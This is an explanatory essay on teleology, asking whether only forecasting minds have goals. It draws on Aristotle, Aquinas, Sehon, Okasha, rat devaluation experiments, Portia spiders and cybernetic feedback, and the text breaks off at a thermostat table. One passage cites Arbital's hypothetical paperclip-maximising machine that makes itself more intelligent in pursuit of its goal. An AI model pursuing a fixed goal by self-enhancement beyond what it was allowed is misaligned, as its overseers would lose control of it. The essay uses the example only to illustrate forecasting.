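# Whether only minds that forecast can have goals, and what it means to say that evolution, plants and physical processes optimise

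## The dispute, the test cases and the senses of the words

Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (an end or goal), is the explanation of a thing by the end it serves. For example, the heart beats in order to move the blood, and the swallow flies south in order to escape the cold. Such explanations are ordinary when the subject is a person, but people also give them, or something very like them, for other subjects. They say that a plant turns in order to catch more light, that a thermostat tries to hold the room at twenty degrees, that evolution maximises fitness, and that water seeks the lowest point.

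Philosophers and scientists disagree about how to take such sentences. Some hold that only a mind that predicts the outcomes of its possible actions, ranks them and acts on the ranking has a goal or maximises anything. On this view, people who use these words of a plant or a river are either speaking metaphorically or projecting a human habit of thought onto it. Others hold that we can define goals and optimisation by how a system behaves, by how it came about, or mathematically, and that a system without a mind may literally fit such a definition.

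### Ten cases

In *Teleological Realism*, the philosopher Scott Sehon (2005) describes seven cases, which Meacham (2018) retells in *Do Plants Have Goals?* They are a rock lying still, a marble rolling down the side of a bowl, a heat-seeking missile turning north, a plant bending towards the sun, a spider crossing its web, a cat climbing a tree and a person called Jackie walking to the kitchen. Hardly anyone hesitates over the first and the last. Jackie goes to the kitchen to get a drink, and nobody explains the rock's stillness by saying that it stays put in order to keep its velocity constant. The cases in between are harder. The missile, for instance, behaves as if it had a goal, but an engineer put the goal there.

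Three more cases are water running downhill, a thermostat and natural selection. Unlike the others, natural selection is a process in a population rather than an object, and it produced the plant, the spider, the cat and Jackie. All ten cases recur throughout the report.

Sehon sets a fairly demanding standard for having goals. According to Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, he requires that an agent act in ways that suit its goals, given its circumstances and beliefs, and that those goals have some value from its own point of view. The cat passes, since eating and being let outside plausibly matter to it. A wasp fails because its evolutionary niche explains its behaviour well enough, which makes it unclear whether the spider would pass. The plant and the missile also fail.

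Sehon also tests whether something has a goal by asking if it would have acted differently had the goal required it. Walden's review, also titled *Teleological Realism*, gives the example of Telemachus, who travelled to Sparta to find his father Odysseus. If that was really his goal, he would have gone to Troy had finding his father required it. This is a good test, but the missile passes it too, because it would have turned south had the hot engine been there. Sehon therefore has to rely mostly on the condition about value to exclude the missile, and that condition comes close to assuming a mind from the start.

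Sehon denies that the plant has goals because "we" are not comfortable calling it an agent. Meacham objects that this is weak evidence, since his wife, a gardener, would be perfectly comfortable doing so. A philosophy professor's sense of what sounds right is a sample of one from an unusual population. The objection is fair, but it only weakens the argument against the plant's having goals and does not show that the plant has them.

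### Aristotle and Aquinas

Aristotle discussed this question in book 2, chapter 8 of the *Physics*, beginning with the argument against his own view. On this argument, rain falls because vapour rises, cools and turns to water, not in order to make the corn grow. The corn happens to benefit, and when the same rain spoils a crop on the threshing floor, nobody supposes that it fell for that purpose. The same might be true of teeth. Perhaps the front ones come up sharp and the back ones broad by necessity, the arrangement happens to suit eating, and animals whose parts happened to suit them less well died out. Empedocles had given an account of this sort, in which man-faced oxen were among the creatures that died out.

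Aristotle answers that whatever happens always or for the most part is not a coincidence, and that whatever is not a coincidence is for an end. Teeth, webs, nests and downward-growing roots are regular, so he concludes that they are for an end. The second premise is weak because, taken at face value, it implies that winter rain is for an end, since that is regular too. It also rules out the kind of process Darwin later described, which regularly produces well-fitted parts although nothing aimed at them.

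Aristotle also answered the objection that nobody sees nature deliberating. He replied that craft does not deliberate either, and that if the shipbuilder's art were inside the timber, the timber would turn into ships by nature. His favourite comparison was with a doctor who treats himself, because the source of the change and the thing that changes are the same. Nobody needs to foresee an end of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) contrasts this view with Plato's, in which a divine craftsman models the world on eternal patterns and living things are his artefacts. Aristotle attributed ends to more things than almost anyone would now. As Meacham notes, he thought that even a rock has an end, which is to reach the centre of the universe.

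In *Summa Theologica*, Thomas Aquinas accepted that natural things have ends but denied that they could have them without an intelligence directing them. This is the Fifth Way, the last of his five arguments for the existence of God. He starts from the premise that natural bodies without intelligence act always or nearly always in the same way, so as to get the best result. He infers that they reach their ends by some tendency and not by luck. But he holds that a thing without knowledge moves towards an end only if something with knowledge directs it, as an archer directs an arrow. He concludes that some intelligent being directs all natural things.

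The argument depends on the premise about the archer, and Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, points out that the Fifth Way states this premise without defending it. Aquinas gives reasons elsewhere. He argues that something must determine why a thing produces one effect and not another. In a person this is the will, and in a stone or an oak it is a natural inclination. But a stone does not know what an end is, so it cannot have set its own, and the end must first have existed in some mind. Weigel thinks Aquinas meant this to cover inanimate bodies too, including fire rising and earth sinking. He also warns that the arrow can mislead, because for Aquinas the inclination belongs to the thing's own nature and is not a push from outside. A heat-seeking missile is a better comparison, because its tendency is built in and keeps working after launch but still comes from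 someone who knew what it was for.

Aquinas therefore partly agrees with each side of the modern dispute. He thought that stones and plants act for ends, but that only a reasoning being does so in the full sense, and that every end depends on a knower. Someone who keeps the premise about knowers but drops the God who directs stones and plants has to conclude that they have no ends. In the following century, William Ockham limited final causes (Aristotle's term for ends that explain) to voluntary action.

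### Why teleology looks suspect

Causes come before their effects, and teleological explanations seem to break that rule. If the spider runs now because of a meal that is still seconds away, a future event appears to cause its running.

This is one of four reasons for suspicion of teleology that the biologist Ernst Mayr listed in 1988, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The others are that teleology seems to require a special life force, that it seems to conflict with mechanical explanation, and that it attributes minds to things that have none. The founders of modern science were blunter. Descartes, quoted in Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, judged the search for purposes to be "of no use in the study of physics".

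Tugby, in *Teleology*, replies to the puzzle about time that the end may never arrive. A knife is for cutting even if it never cuts anything. If a missile chases a decoy and misses the aircraft, its target was still the aircraft. An event that never happens causes nothing, so whatever explains the missile's turning must already exist when it turns.

The reply works, but it leaves the harder problem of what makes something the end if it need not come about. When the missile follows a flare, one can say that its goal was the aircraft and it made a mistake, or that its goal was heat and it made none. Since the end may never exist, something in the present or the past has to settle which description is right. This could be an intention that the agent formed beforehand, a mechanism that already contains a setting or a set of instructions, or a history in which earlier things of the same kind had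 that effect and persisted because of it. Rival accounts of goals differ largely over which of these they accept. Sehon accepts none of them as the explanation. He holds that a teleological explanation cites a future state and is not causal. Walden objects that the standing of a future state of affairs is itself a mystery.

### Goal, function and score

Several of the words in this dispute differ in meaning, though they sound interchangeable. A *goal* is the end state towards which some behaviour or process tends, such as the stream where a salmon hatched and to which it returns. Only things that act or unfold have goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that one can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. A *purpose*, strictly, is a goal that somebody has in mind, as Jackie does and as the engineer did for the missile.

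A *function* is what a trait or part is for, which on the leading account means the past effect for which selection favoured it. Goal and function often coincide, but they can differ. For example, some freshwater plankton rise and sink each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Constant light is the goal, in the sense that the plankton will follow the light from an experimenter's lamp. But Okasha thinks selection more likely favoured the behaviour for a benefit that correlates with the light level, such as avoiding predators.

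An *objective function* is a rule that gives each possible state of a system a score. It is unrelated to function in the biologist's sense. Examples are the marble's height above the table and the gap between the room's temperature and the thermostat's setting. Anybody can write such a rule for anything, including the rock, so having an objective function doesn't show that a system optimises or has a goal. *Optimisation* is a process that reliably drives a score in one direction. The direction can be up or down, since minimising a score is the same as maximising its negative. Definitions differ on how reliably the process must do this, and from how many starting points.

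People use "maximise" in three senses. An island with two hills, one 300 metres high and the other 400, can illustrate them, with height as the score.

"Maximise" can be used in three senses: *aim* (trying for the greatest value), *procedure* (comparing the options within reach and taking the best) and *result* (ending up with the greatest value). For example, a walker in thick fog wants to reach the highest point of an island. She takes the steepest way up at every step and finishes on the smaller of two hills, so she maximised height as aim and procedure but not as result. A boulder that a glacier left on top of the larger hill maximises height only as result. A clerk who marks the largest number in a list of spot heights follows the procedure and gets the right result, but he doesn't care about height and is only trying to finish the job.

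The marble in the bowl minimises its height only in the sense of result, since nothing in the marble compares one spot with another. Even that result requires a smooth bowl, because a dent partway down will hold the marble, as the smaller hill held the walker. It is easy to mistake a result for an aim by seeing that a thing ended at the top of some scale and concluding that it was trying to get there. This mistake is most tempting with natural selection.

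### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection takes place wherever individuals differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Traits associated with more offspring then become more common. Suppose one microbe in a hundred carries a variant, and carriers leave on average 1.1 surviving offspring for every 1.0 that the others leave. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a tenth each generation, so carriers make up about half the population after 48 generations and more than 99 per cent after 100. Mutations keep supplying new differences, and over long periods small changes can add up to an eye or a wing. *Fitness* is the expected number of offspring, not the actual number, so an animal killed by lightning may have been fitter than one that survived. *Inclusive fitness* also counts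 an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. Nothing in this process makes a forecast, since the variant spreads because its carriers have already left more offspring.

Natural selection enters the dispute twice, as a process and through the organisms it produces. Many twentieth-century biologists denied that the process has a goal but accepted that organisms have goals, and Colin Pittendrigh coined the word *teleonomy* in 1958 to distinguish the end-directedness of organisms from that of the process. Later biologists often use the language of goals more freely. Okasha quotes a textbook that calls reproduction "the primary goal of any organism", and cites the theorist Alan Grafen, for whom organisms pursue a quantity that they try to maximise. Okasha reads such language, when applied to a honeybee, as a statement about why its behaviour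 evolved. He thinks that hormones drive the bee itself, which wants nothing.

### What the words mean and what the cases share

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Mayr and other writers of his period would call an insect's flight towards a lamp goal-directed, because the flight has a regular endpoint. Researchers on animal minds use the same flight as their standard example of behaviour that is not goal-directed, because they reserve the term for behaviour that comes from something like beliefs and desires. The two groups could still agree about everything that happens in the insect.

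Other disagreements are about facts, which no choice of definition can settle. The hunting spider *Portia* makes long detours to reach its prey, losing sight of it on the way, and seems to survey the ground before it sets off. Experiments that Okasha describes found that the spider steers from moment to moment by whether horizontal lines are in view, rather than planning its route. This simple rule takes it round by the most direct way.

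Most of the ten cases raise both questions at once, so people can easily argue about one while thinking they are arguing about the other. A reader of Meacham's essay told him that he should have defined "goal" first and then checked whether plants meet the definition. Meacham answered that starting with a definition would be arbitrary, because the concept is fuzzy and the list of cases is meant to sharpen it. Both are partly right. We already know how a thermostat works, so whether it has a goal can only be a question about the word. But some uses of a word are better than others, because the things they group together turn out to have more in common than the feature first used to group them.

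Whether "goal-directed" is such a word is a factual question, and Okasha has doubts. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a leg, and a salmon finds its stream. Each reliably reaches an endpoint despite disturbances, yet a biologist who knows how one of them does it learns nothing about the others. Okasha suggests that they may have in common only the reaction they provoke in human onlookers. If so, calling the goal a property of the salamander would be what others call the mind projection fallacy. The alternative he finds most promising is that such processes share an inner state that represents the end and helps to bring it about, though he leaves open whether a developing tadpole has one.

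## The case that a goal requires a mind that forecasts

Jackie walks to the kitchen because she wants a drink and expects to find one there. On the strictest view of goals, other things have goals only if they too act on forecasts of what their actions will bring about.

### Four requirements

A *consequentialist reasoner* predicts the outcomes of possible actions, ranks those outcomes, searches for actions worth considering, and takes the action whose predicted outcome ranks highest. The term is unrelated to consequentialism in ethics.

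The online encyclopedia Arbital's article *Consequentialist cognition* illustrates this with an imaginary machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. If we expect the machine to make itself more intelligent when it gets the chance, we are assuming that it can predict the results of doing so and of not doing so, predicts more paperclips if it does, prefers more paperclips to fewer, and acts on the prediction. The article doesn't list search as a separate step, but any real reasoner needs it, because its options aren't given in advance. One way to search is to start from the desired outcome, ask what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, and continue until the answer is something the reasoner can do now.

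A reasoner that faces uncertain outcomes needs to assign them numerical values as well as rank them. Suppose a chess player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. One move guarantees a draw, while another gives a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance of losing. The ranking alone does not determine which move is better. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, the safe move has an expected score of 0.5 and the risky one 0.4, so the player should take the draw. But if only a win will secure the tournament, a draw is worth no more than a loss, and the risky move is better.

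A chess program that searches ahead is the clearest case outside the animal world. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, which makes 400 sequences after one move by each side, and the number grows very fast with further moves. The program follows these branches to some depth and scores the positions at the end. It then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best score. It meets all four requirements, but only within a narrow domain, because it forecasts nothing outside the game. A human player can also forecast what follows from the game. In Arbital's example, winning the game wins a tournament, the prize money pays for a rented car, and the car gets the player to the supermarket for milk.

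The strict view combines two claims, that a goal requires forecasting and that it requires a mind. The chess program forecasts and chooses, so it has the goal of winning if that is all a goal requires. If a goal also requires a mind, the program still lacks something, perhaps consciousness, or outcomes that matter to the program itself, which is roughly Sehon's requirement.

Of the ten cases, Jackie meets the four requirements, the cat probably does, and the spider is harder to judge. The rock, the marble, the water and the thermostat predict nothing. The plant responds to where the light is now, and a simple heat-seeking missile responds to where the heat is now, but a missile that predicted the aircraft's path and compared ways of intercepting it would qualify. Natural selection is at most a *pseudoconsequentialist*, a system that behaves as if it chose by future results although only past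 results shaped it.

### The argument from absent goals

Why should anyone accept such a demanding standard? The main argument starts from the old puzzle about causes and time:

1. A goal explains what a thing is doing now.
2. The goal lies in the future and may never exist.
3. What does not exist cannot cause anything.
4. So something that exists now must do the explaining, and this is a representation of the goal.
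5. Only minds have such representations.
6. So only minds have goals.

A representation is an inner state that stands for something, possibly something absent, and that can be inaccurate. The argument is very natural for human action. Garson's *Function and Teleology* gives the example of someone who exercises for the sake of her health. She exercises because she now has an idea of being healthy, believes that exercise will make her healthy and wants it to, not because her future health causes her to exercise now.

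In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin treats the premise that future goals cannot cause behaviour as part of a view that behavioural science took from classical physics. On this view, causation is linear, with causes coming before effects. He argues that this does not fit systems with negative feedback, in which output alters input, and that organisms are collections of such systems. His argument may be a good reason to change how psychologists analyse their data, but it doesn't show that future goals can cause behaviour. A room's future temperature does not cause its thermostat to switch the heating on. The heating comes on, the room warms a little later, and the warmer air then causes the thermostat to switch the heating off.

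The possibility that the goal never exists is a bigger problem for accounts that avoid representation. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used this problem in 1959 to argue against defining goals by outward behaviour, and Tugby traces it back to Richard Taylor in 1950. Okasha gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. We want to say that the stream is its goal, but the fish will never arrive, so its goal can't be the place where its journey reliably ends. Signals from the stream can't be steering it either, because the stream is gone.

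Scheffler's example was a dog shut in a cave, pawing at the door. On one account, getting out is the goal of the pawing, even if nobody opens the door, because the dog *would* leave if someone did. Tugby reports the philosopher Lowell Nissen's objection that the dog may want to get out, feel the freezing air when the door opens, and stay where it is. The prediction that it would leave is then false, even though leaving was its goal. Adding "provided that its goal doesn't change" would make the definition of a goal circular. Adding "in ideal conditions" is no better, because we have to know the dog's goal to know which conditions are ideal for it.

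Tugby also worries that even if someone found a wording that worked, something must make it true that the dog would leave. The obvious candidate is something about the dog's present state, which for a dog is plausibly a desire to get out. So the argument is right that something other than the future event has to fix the goal.

It is much less clear that this present state has to be a representation. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never touches water. Its solubility is a present property that concerns a possible outcome, yet the lump does not represent itself dissolving. Tugby favours a theory on which such properties are directed at their outcomes as a basic fact, and on which the goals of many complex systems rest on them. The theory requires accepting a lot of metaphysics, and sceptics will say that it names the puzzle without solving it. But anyone who finds the lump's solubility unmysterious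 already accepts that a present state can be directed at an absent outcome without representing it. Another alternative to representation is to appeal to the past, as the leading account of functions does.

Even if every goal requires a representation of an end, such a representation is not a forecast. Young salmon learn the smell of their home stream and follow it back years later as adults. If the stored smell represents the stream, it can do so even in a fish that never predicts or compares the results of turning left and right. The argument from absent goals therefore supports requiring something like a target, but the strict view needs other reasons for also requiring prediction, ranking and search.

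### Tadpoles and woodpeckers

Anyone who holds that only minds have goals must explain what biologists are doing when they attribute goals to things without minds. Andrew Woodfield's answer in *Teleology* (1976) is that we have two concepts of a goal. The core concept is of something that an agent wants to achieve, and the broader one covers any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. On his view, talk of the goals of plants or machines extends the mental case by analogy. Millikan, a philosopher who defines functions by their history, points out that Woodfield set out to state when sentences containing "in order to" correctly apply. His theory is primarily about what people mean, and people could mean this while being wrong about what plants and machines have in common with minds.

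Ernest Nagel replied with the example of a tadpole. He considered its growth into a frog a genuine goal-directed process, so on the view he was answering, the tadpole should have an inner state that resembles wanting to be a frog. The only candidate is some complicated part of its genetic material, and Nagel saw no useful sense in which that resembles a belief or a desire. Okasha thinks this reply is strong, because building a body is not much like pursuing an aim.

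The objection shows that analogy cannot support everything biologists have described as goal-directed, but it doesn't show that the tadpole has a goal. Nagel assumed that it does. A defender of the mental view can deny this and say that people talk about tadpoles this way because they can't help picturing a planner. Okasha allows that this part of Woodfield's view may survive.

Kant took a similar position in one of his discussions of purpose in nature. According to Garson, he held there that a living thing can be a natural end only if some mind had an idea of it beforehand. But science cannot cite a mind outside nature as a cause. Kant concluded that a biologist may study an eye as if someone had designed it for seeing, since this suggests good questions, but may not use a designer to answer them. Garson lists several twentieth-century philosophers, including C. D. Broad and Michael Ruse,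 who also explained purposes in nature by analogy with conscious design.

Mark Bedau attacked this family of views in *Against Mentalism in Teleology* (1990). Mentalism is the thesis that purposes depend on minds, and Bedau's alternative makes them depend on value instead. *Goal-directed systems and the good* begins with a woodpecker hunting for grubs and a pendulum swinging to rest. The bird is clearly goal-directed and the pendulum isn't, but both tend towards an end state, so theories based only on such a tendency have trouble telling them apart. Bedau proposes that value makes the difference, since grubs are good for the woodpecker but hanging straight down isn't good for the pendulum.

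This explains why mentalism is tempting, because people usually act for the sake of something they take to be good. It also explains how mentalism could be false, because things can be good for an organism that has no idea of them, as water is good for a plant. As Garson observes, we can coherently attribute interests to organisms that lack the kind of mental life mentalism requires.

A drawback of Bedau's approach is that it makes facts about goals depend on facts about what is good, and philosophers have never agreed on how such facts fit into the natural world. One can replace "good for the plant" with "helps it survive and reproduce", which a biologist can measure, but then the account explains goals by survival and reproduction instead of value. Still, Bedau's approach improves on Sehon's in one respect, because it requires only that the goal be good for the agent, not that it have value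 from the agent's own point of view.

### Representations outside the mind

The premise that only minds have representations is the easiest to test, because cognitive scientists attribute representations to many things that are not conscious minds. Okasha says it is a commonplace in the field that organisms and their subsystems contain "sub-personal" representations, which stand for conditions inside or outside the body without anyone being aware of them. Some animal behaviour works by comparing a stored target with the present state and reducing the difference. If a stored target can represent an end, then we cannot infer a conscious mind from a representation of an end, even in animals.

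In 1979 Fred Adams went further and argued that a feedback system is steered by a representation of its target, not by the target itself, and that the position of a thermostat's dial can be that representation. If someone sets the dial to twenty degrees on a night when the boiler is broken, the room never gets near twenty, but twenty is still the target because the dial is set to it. The argument from absent goals gave this role to a representation, and a device as simple as a bent strip of metal can fill it.

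Tugby finds it hard to believe that the thermostat literally represents anything. The "20" on the dial is a representation for the people who read it, but Adams needs one that belongs to the device. Tugby also mentions the philosopher Franz Brentano's thesis that intentionality, or being *about* something, is the mark of the mental. On that thesis, a dial that was really about a temperature would count as mental. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* instead allows genuine goals only where no single mechanical generalisation covers the behaviour. The thermostat fails this test because one generalisation, that the switch closes below a certain temperature, covers everything it does. A cat after food may climb, wait, dig or cry at a door. No single mechanical generalisation covers these movements, but "it does what it thinks will get it food" does.

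That test captures a real difference, but one of degree. A thermostat with a clock, a humidity sensor and a record of the family's habits needs several generalisations, and with enough work a physiologist might find a finite set that covers the cat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that it is notoriously hard to say how any physical state, including a brain state, can be about something. Thoughts about things that do not exist are an especially hard case, and some philosophers have concluded that no explanation is possible. The argument from absent goals uses representation to explain how behaviour can concern something absent. If nobody can explain how a thought can be about something absent, the argument has moved the puzzle from goals to thoughts.

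The most developed attempts to explain representation may reverse the order of the argument, because they explain representations by their functions. Several philosophers, including Millikan and Fred Dretske, have proposed that misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction, like a heart's failure to pump blood, in which a sign fails to do what it is for. Garson thinks this is more promising than explaining functions by representations, because functions are much more widespread. The heart is for pumping blood and represents nothing, while most representations plausibly have the function of guiding behaviour. If these philosophers are right, purposes came before minds, and minds can think about absent things only because evolution had already produced parts that were for something. Anyone who holds that purposes require minds has to reject this approach or argue in a circle.

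### Rats that stop pressing

Experiments can help determine whether an animal acts on a forecast. Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist at Cambridge, proposed two criteria, which Okasha describes. The action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome, and on the causal link between the action and the outcome. If the experimenter changes which action produces the food, for example, the animal must be able to learn this.

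*Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, which C. D. Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, reports the classic test of the first criterion. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then removed the lever and made one food repellent by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

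The experiment tests forecasting because pressing the lever no longer delivered food. If pellets had still arrived, a rat could have learned directly that pressing now led to something nasty. Without them, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had been sick, so sickness alone cannot explain the difference. The theory that reward merely strengthens a connection between seeing a lever and pressing it cannot explain the difference either, because such a connection would contain no information about which food the lever produces.

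In a study published in 1982, Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had pressed for 100 pellets before they were put off the food cut back on pressing. Rats that had pressed for 500 carried on at about the same rate as rats that still liked the pellets. Before the test, both groups would have looked the same to an observer, or the heavily trained rats would have looked, if anything, more determined. Yet by Dickinson's criteria, the lightly trained rats were pursuing food and the heavily trained rats were acting from habit.

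This is some of the best evidence that forecasting marks a real difference between kinds of behaviour. It also suggests that the question "Do rats have goals?" is badly put, since the same rat can press the same lever because it forecasts the result at one stage of training and out of habit at another. Presumably Jackie's walk to the kitchen could also become a habit if she made it every evening at nine. In people, however, this change has proved hard to produce in the laboratory. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had tried to induce habits through extended training in five experiments and failed in all of them.

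The lever experiment is a limited test of the strict view, because a rat that presses less has shown something like prediction and ranking, but with a single lever it has hardly had to search. But Okasha thinks Dickinson's second criterion is too demanding, because an animal could act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn new causal links between its actions and rewards. He would count behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no explanation without beliefs and desires is feasible. He admits that this standard is vaguer. Another drawback is that the verdict depends on how good people are at thinking of simple explanations.

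Researchers have applied this looser standard to birds. A piping plover drags its wing as though broken when a predator comes near the nest, and adjusts the display to the predator's position and movement. Scrub jays delay hiding food while other birds are watching. The researchers argue that the plover wants to lead the intruder away and that the jay expects theft. Other writers would not grant goals even to the rat. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language cannot have beliefs, and the ethologist David McFarland held that people don't have goals either and that natural selection has led them to believe wrongly that they do. Okasha gives little weight to arguments against animal beliefs that rest on no evidence about animals. If inner representations cause human behaviour, shared ancestry and similar nervous systems make it likely that they cause some animal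 behaviour too.

### What the spider knows

The spider *Portia* has served as a warning against attributing beliefs too freely. Okasha attributes its detours to a rule about horizontal lines. On his account, anyone who explained a detour by the spider's beliefs would be wrong and would also have less reason to look for the rule.

A later experiment complicates the case. In *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators* (2016), Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species from *Portia*'s subfamily. Each spider began on top of a tower from which it could see two boxes, one with prey and one without. The boxes were too far to reach by jumping, and water, which these spiders avoid, surrounded the platform below. To reach the prey, a spider had to climb down and take one of two roundabout walkways. After leaving the tower, it could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had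 to pass the start of the wrong walkway before reaching the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than chance.

A rule that uses only what is in view cannot produce this result, because the prey was out of view when the spider chose. The spider must have retained some information from the tower. Cross and Jackson conclude that this was a representation, which seems fair if the word covers any stored state that stands for something absent. The line-following rule may still explain how the spider's gaze traced a route while it looked around. But the experiment doesn't show that the spider imagined both walks and compared where they ended. It could have picked out a walkway while still on the tower and remembered only where to go. *Portia* therefore probably has an inner state about an absent end, which is the standard that the argument from absent goals supports, but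 it doesn't clearly meet the four requirements.

### A robot that shoots at blue

We have to infer the mechanism behind an animal's behaviour, but *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, describes a machine whose whole program the reader knows. The robot rolls forward and sweeps a camera across the scene. Whenever the blue component of the image passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires a laser at that spot and moves on. An observer would soon conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

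If the robot is in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, it fires at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector, even though destroying the projector would remove the blue. If someone fits a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it leaves blue things alone and fires at yellow ones. It does nothing to stop anyone from fitting the lens. Adding a human-level intelligence that understands holograms would not change this behaviour as long as the original program still controlled the laser. The essay concludes that the robot executes a behaviour and does not maximise or minimise anything. If anyone had the goal of destroying blue things, it was the people who built the robot.

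The goal could be described more exactly to fit the robot's behaviour, for example as minimising whatever the camera registers as blue, except holograms. The essay compares this to drawing a curve through every point on a graph, which fits all the data but predicts nothing new. The original description was already too generous, because white light contains plenty of blue and the robot would presumably fire at a white wall too.

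In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai proposed a second robot with exactly the same behaviour but a different program. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and gives every blue cell a negative score. It therefore forecasts the results of its actions, ranks them and chooses between them. It too fires uselessly at the hologram, because its model includes nothing about holograms.

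Because the second robot forecasts, it can be wrong. It predicts that the hologram will change colour, and the hologram does not, whereas the first robot predicts nothing. The second robot also has separate parts for what it expects and what it prefers. If an engineer corrects its model to include projectors, it will fire at the projector without any new instruction about projectors. If she reverses the sign of its scores, it will start protecting blue things. The first robot has no model or scores to change, so she would have to write each new response herself. This resembles the devaluation experiment in rats, where changing the value of the food changed what the lightly trained animals did. But the difference between the robots only shows when somebody makes such a change. Until then, nobody can tell them apart by watching them, and a person who thinks that only one has a goal has to look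 inside.

However, forecasting does not settle what the second robot's goal is. Wei Dai asked what the robot really wants, given that the world is not made of coloured cells. One answer in the discussion was that it wants fewer blue cells in its model, in which case blinding its own camera might serve as well as shooting. Another was that it wants to take whichever action its current model rates best, which may not correspond to any consistent preference about the real world. The same doubt arose over the missile, whose goal could be the aircraft or merely heat. Forecasting was supposed to remove that doubt, but it does so only if the things the mind forecasts about match things in the world.

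### Whether people maximise

The last of the four requirements is to take the best action, and people often don't. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that real decision-makers have neither the information nor the computing power needed to maximise. Instead they *satisfice*, his word for setting a standard that is good enough and accepting the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide to accept any offer of £300,000 or more. She refuses offers of £270,000 and £290,000, then sells for £305,000, although the next caller would have paid £320,000. If no good offer had come for months, she would have lowered her standard.

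"Maximise" can describe a procedure, a result or an aim. The seller did not follow a maximising procedure, because she never compared all the offers, and she did not get the maximum result, because she missed the highest one. Her aim may have been to maximise, if she would have liked as much money as possible. But many people in her position want a fair price and to be done with the sale, so they don't maximise in any of the three senses. They still have a goal, and they still reach it by forecasting.

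Economists' standard reply is that satisficing is maximising once the time and risk of searching are counted. Waiting for another offer takes time and might leave the seller with nothing, so selling at £305,000 may have been the best decision overall. This is sometimes right, but to work out the best moment to stop, she would need to know how likely better offers are. Finding that out takes time and effort too, as does deciding how long to spend on it. At some point she has to stop without having calculated that stopping is best. One can always suppose some further drawback to the alternatives that makes her choice optimal, but if this can be done for any choice, the theory doesn't distinguish people who maximise from those who don't.

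The strict view can still hold if it drops the word "best". A consequentialist reasoner would then be a system that predicts outcomes, judges them by some standard, searches for an option that meets it, and acts on that option. The house seller qualifies, and so does Jackie, although she went to the kitchen without comparing every drink she could have found nearby. But the view would also have to drop the claim that minds maximise literally while other things do so only metaphorically, because a chess program that scores every line within its reach and plays the highest comes closer to literal maximising than most people do in most decisions.

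## Goals defined by behaviour: feedback, persistence and self-maintenance

On the strict view, a thermostat is no closer to having a goal than a rock is, because neither forecasts anything. But unlike a rock, a thermostat brings the room back to the set temperature when the room drifts from it. In 1943 three scientists proposed that purpose consists in this kind of correction.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth grew out of that work and became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

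### Steering by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is *active* if the thing itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if one may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose in this sense. A roulette wheel is designed to have none. A clock is made for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its hands don't move towards any final position.

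The three scientists admit that "may interpret" is vague. Their more exact notion is *negative feedback*, in which the gap between a thing's present state and its goal controls what it does next, so as to close the gap. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour of this kind. A snake's strike at a frog doesn't qualify. The strike is probably over before a signal could travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles, so the snake can't correct its aim on the way.

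Prediction only subdivides behaviour that already counts as goal-directed. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to and shows no sign of predicting where a moving source will go next. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two paths, the target's and the stone's, which Rosenblueth and colleagues call second-order prediction. On this scheme the amoeba and the cat both have goals, and prediction only makes the cat better equipped to reach its own.

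The scheme also avoids the old puzzle about causes that come after their effects, because the error that steers the torpedo exists while the torpedo is being steered. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that scientists had rejected purpose along with backward causation, when they should have rejected only backward causation.

### A thermostat in numbers

Suppose a thermostat controls a unit that can both heat and cool a room. The *set point*, the temperature on the dial, is 20°C. Every ten minutes the thermostat measures the room's temperature, and the *error* is the set point minus that measurement. The unit then changes the room's temperature by half the error. For simplicity, the room loses heat only when someone opens a window.

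| Minutes | Room (°C) | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | +2 |
| 10 | 18 | 2 | +1 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 30 | 16 | 4 | +2 |
| 40 | 18 | 2 | +1 |
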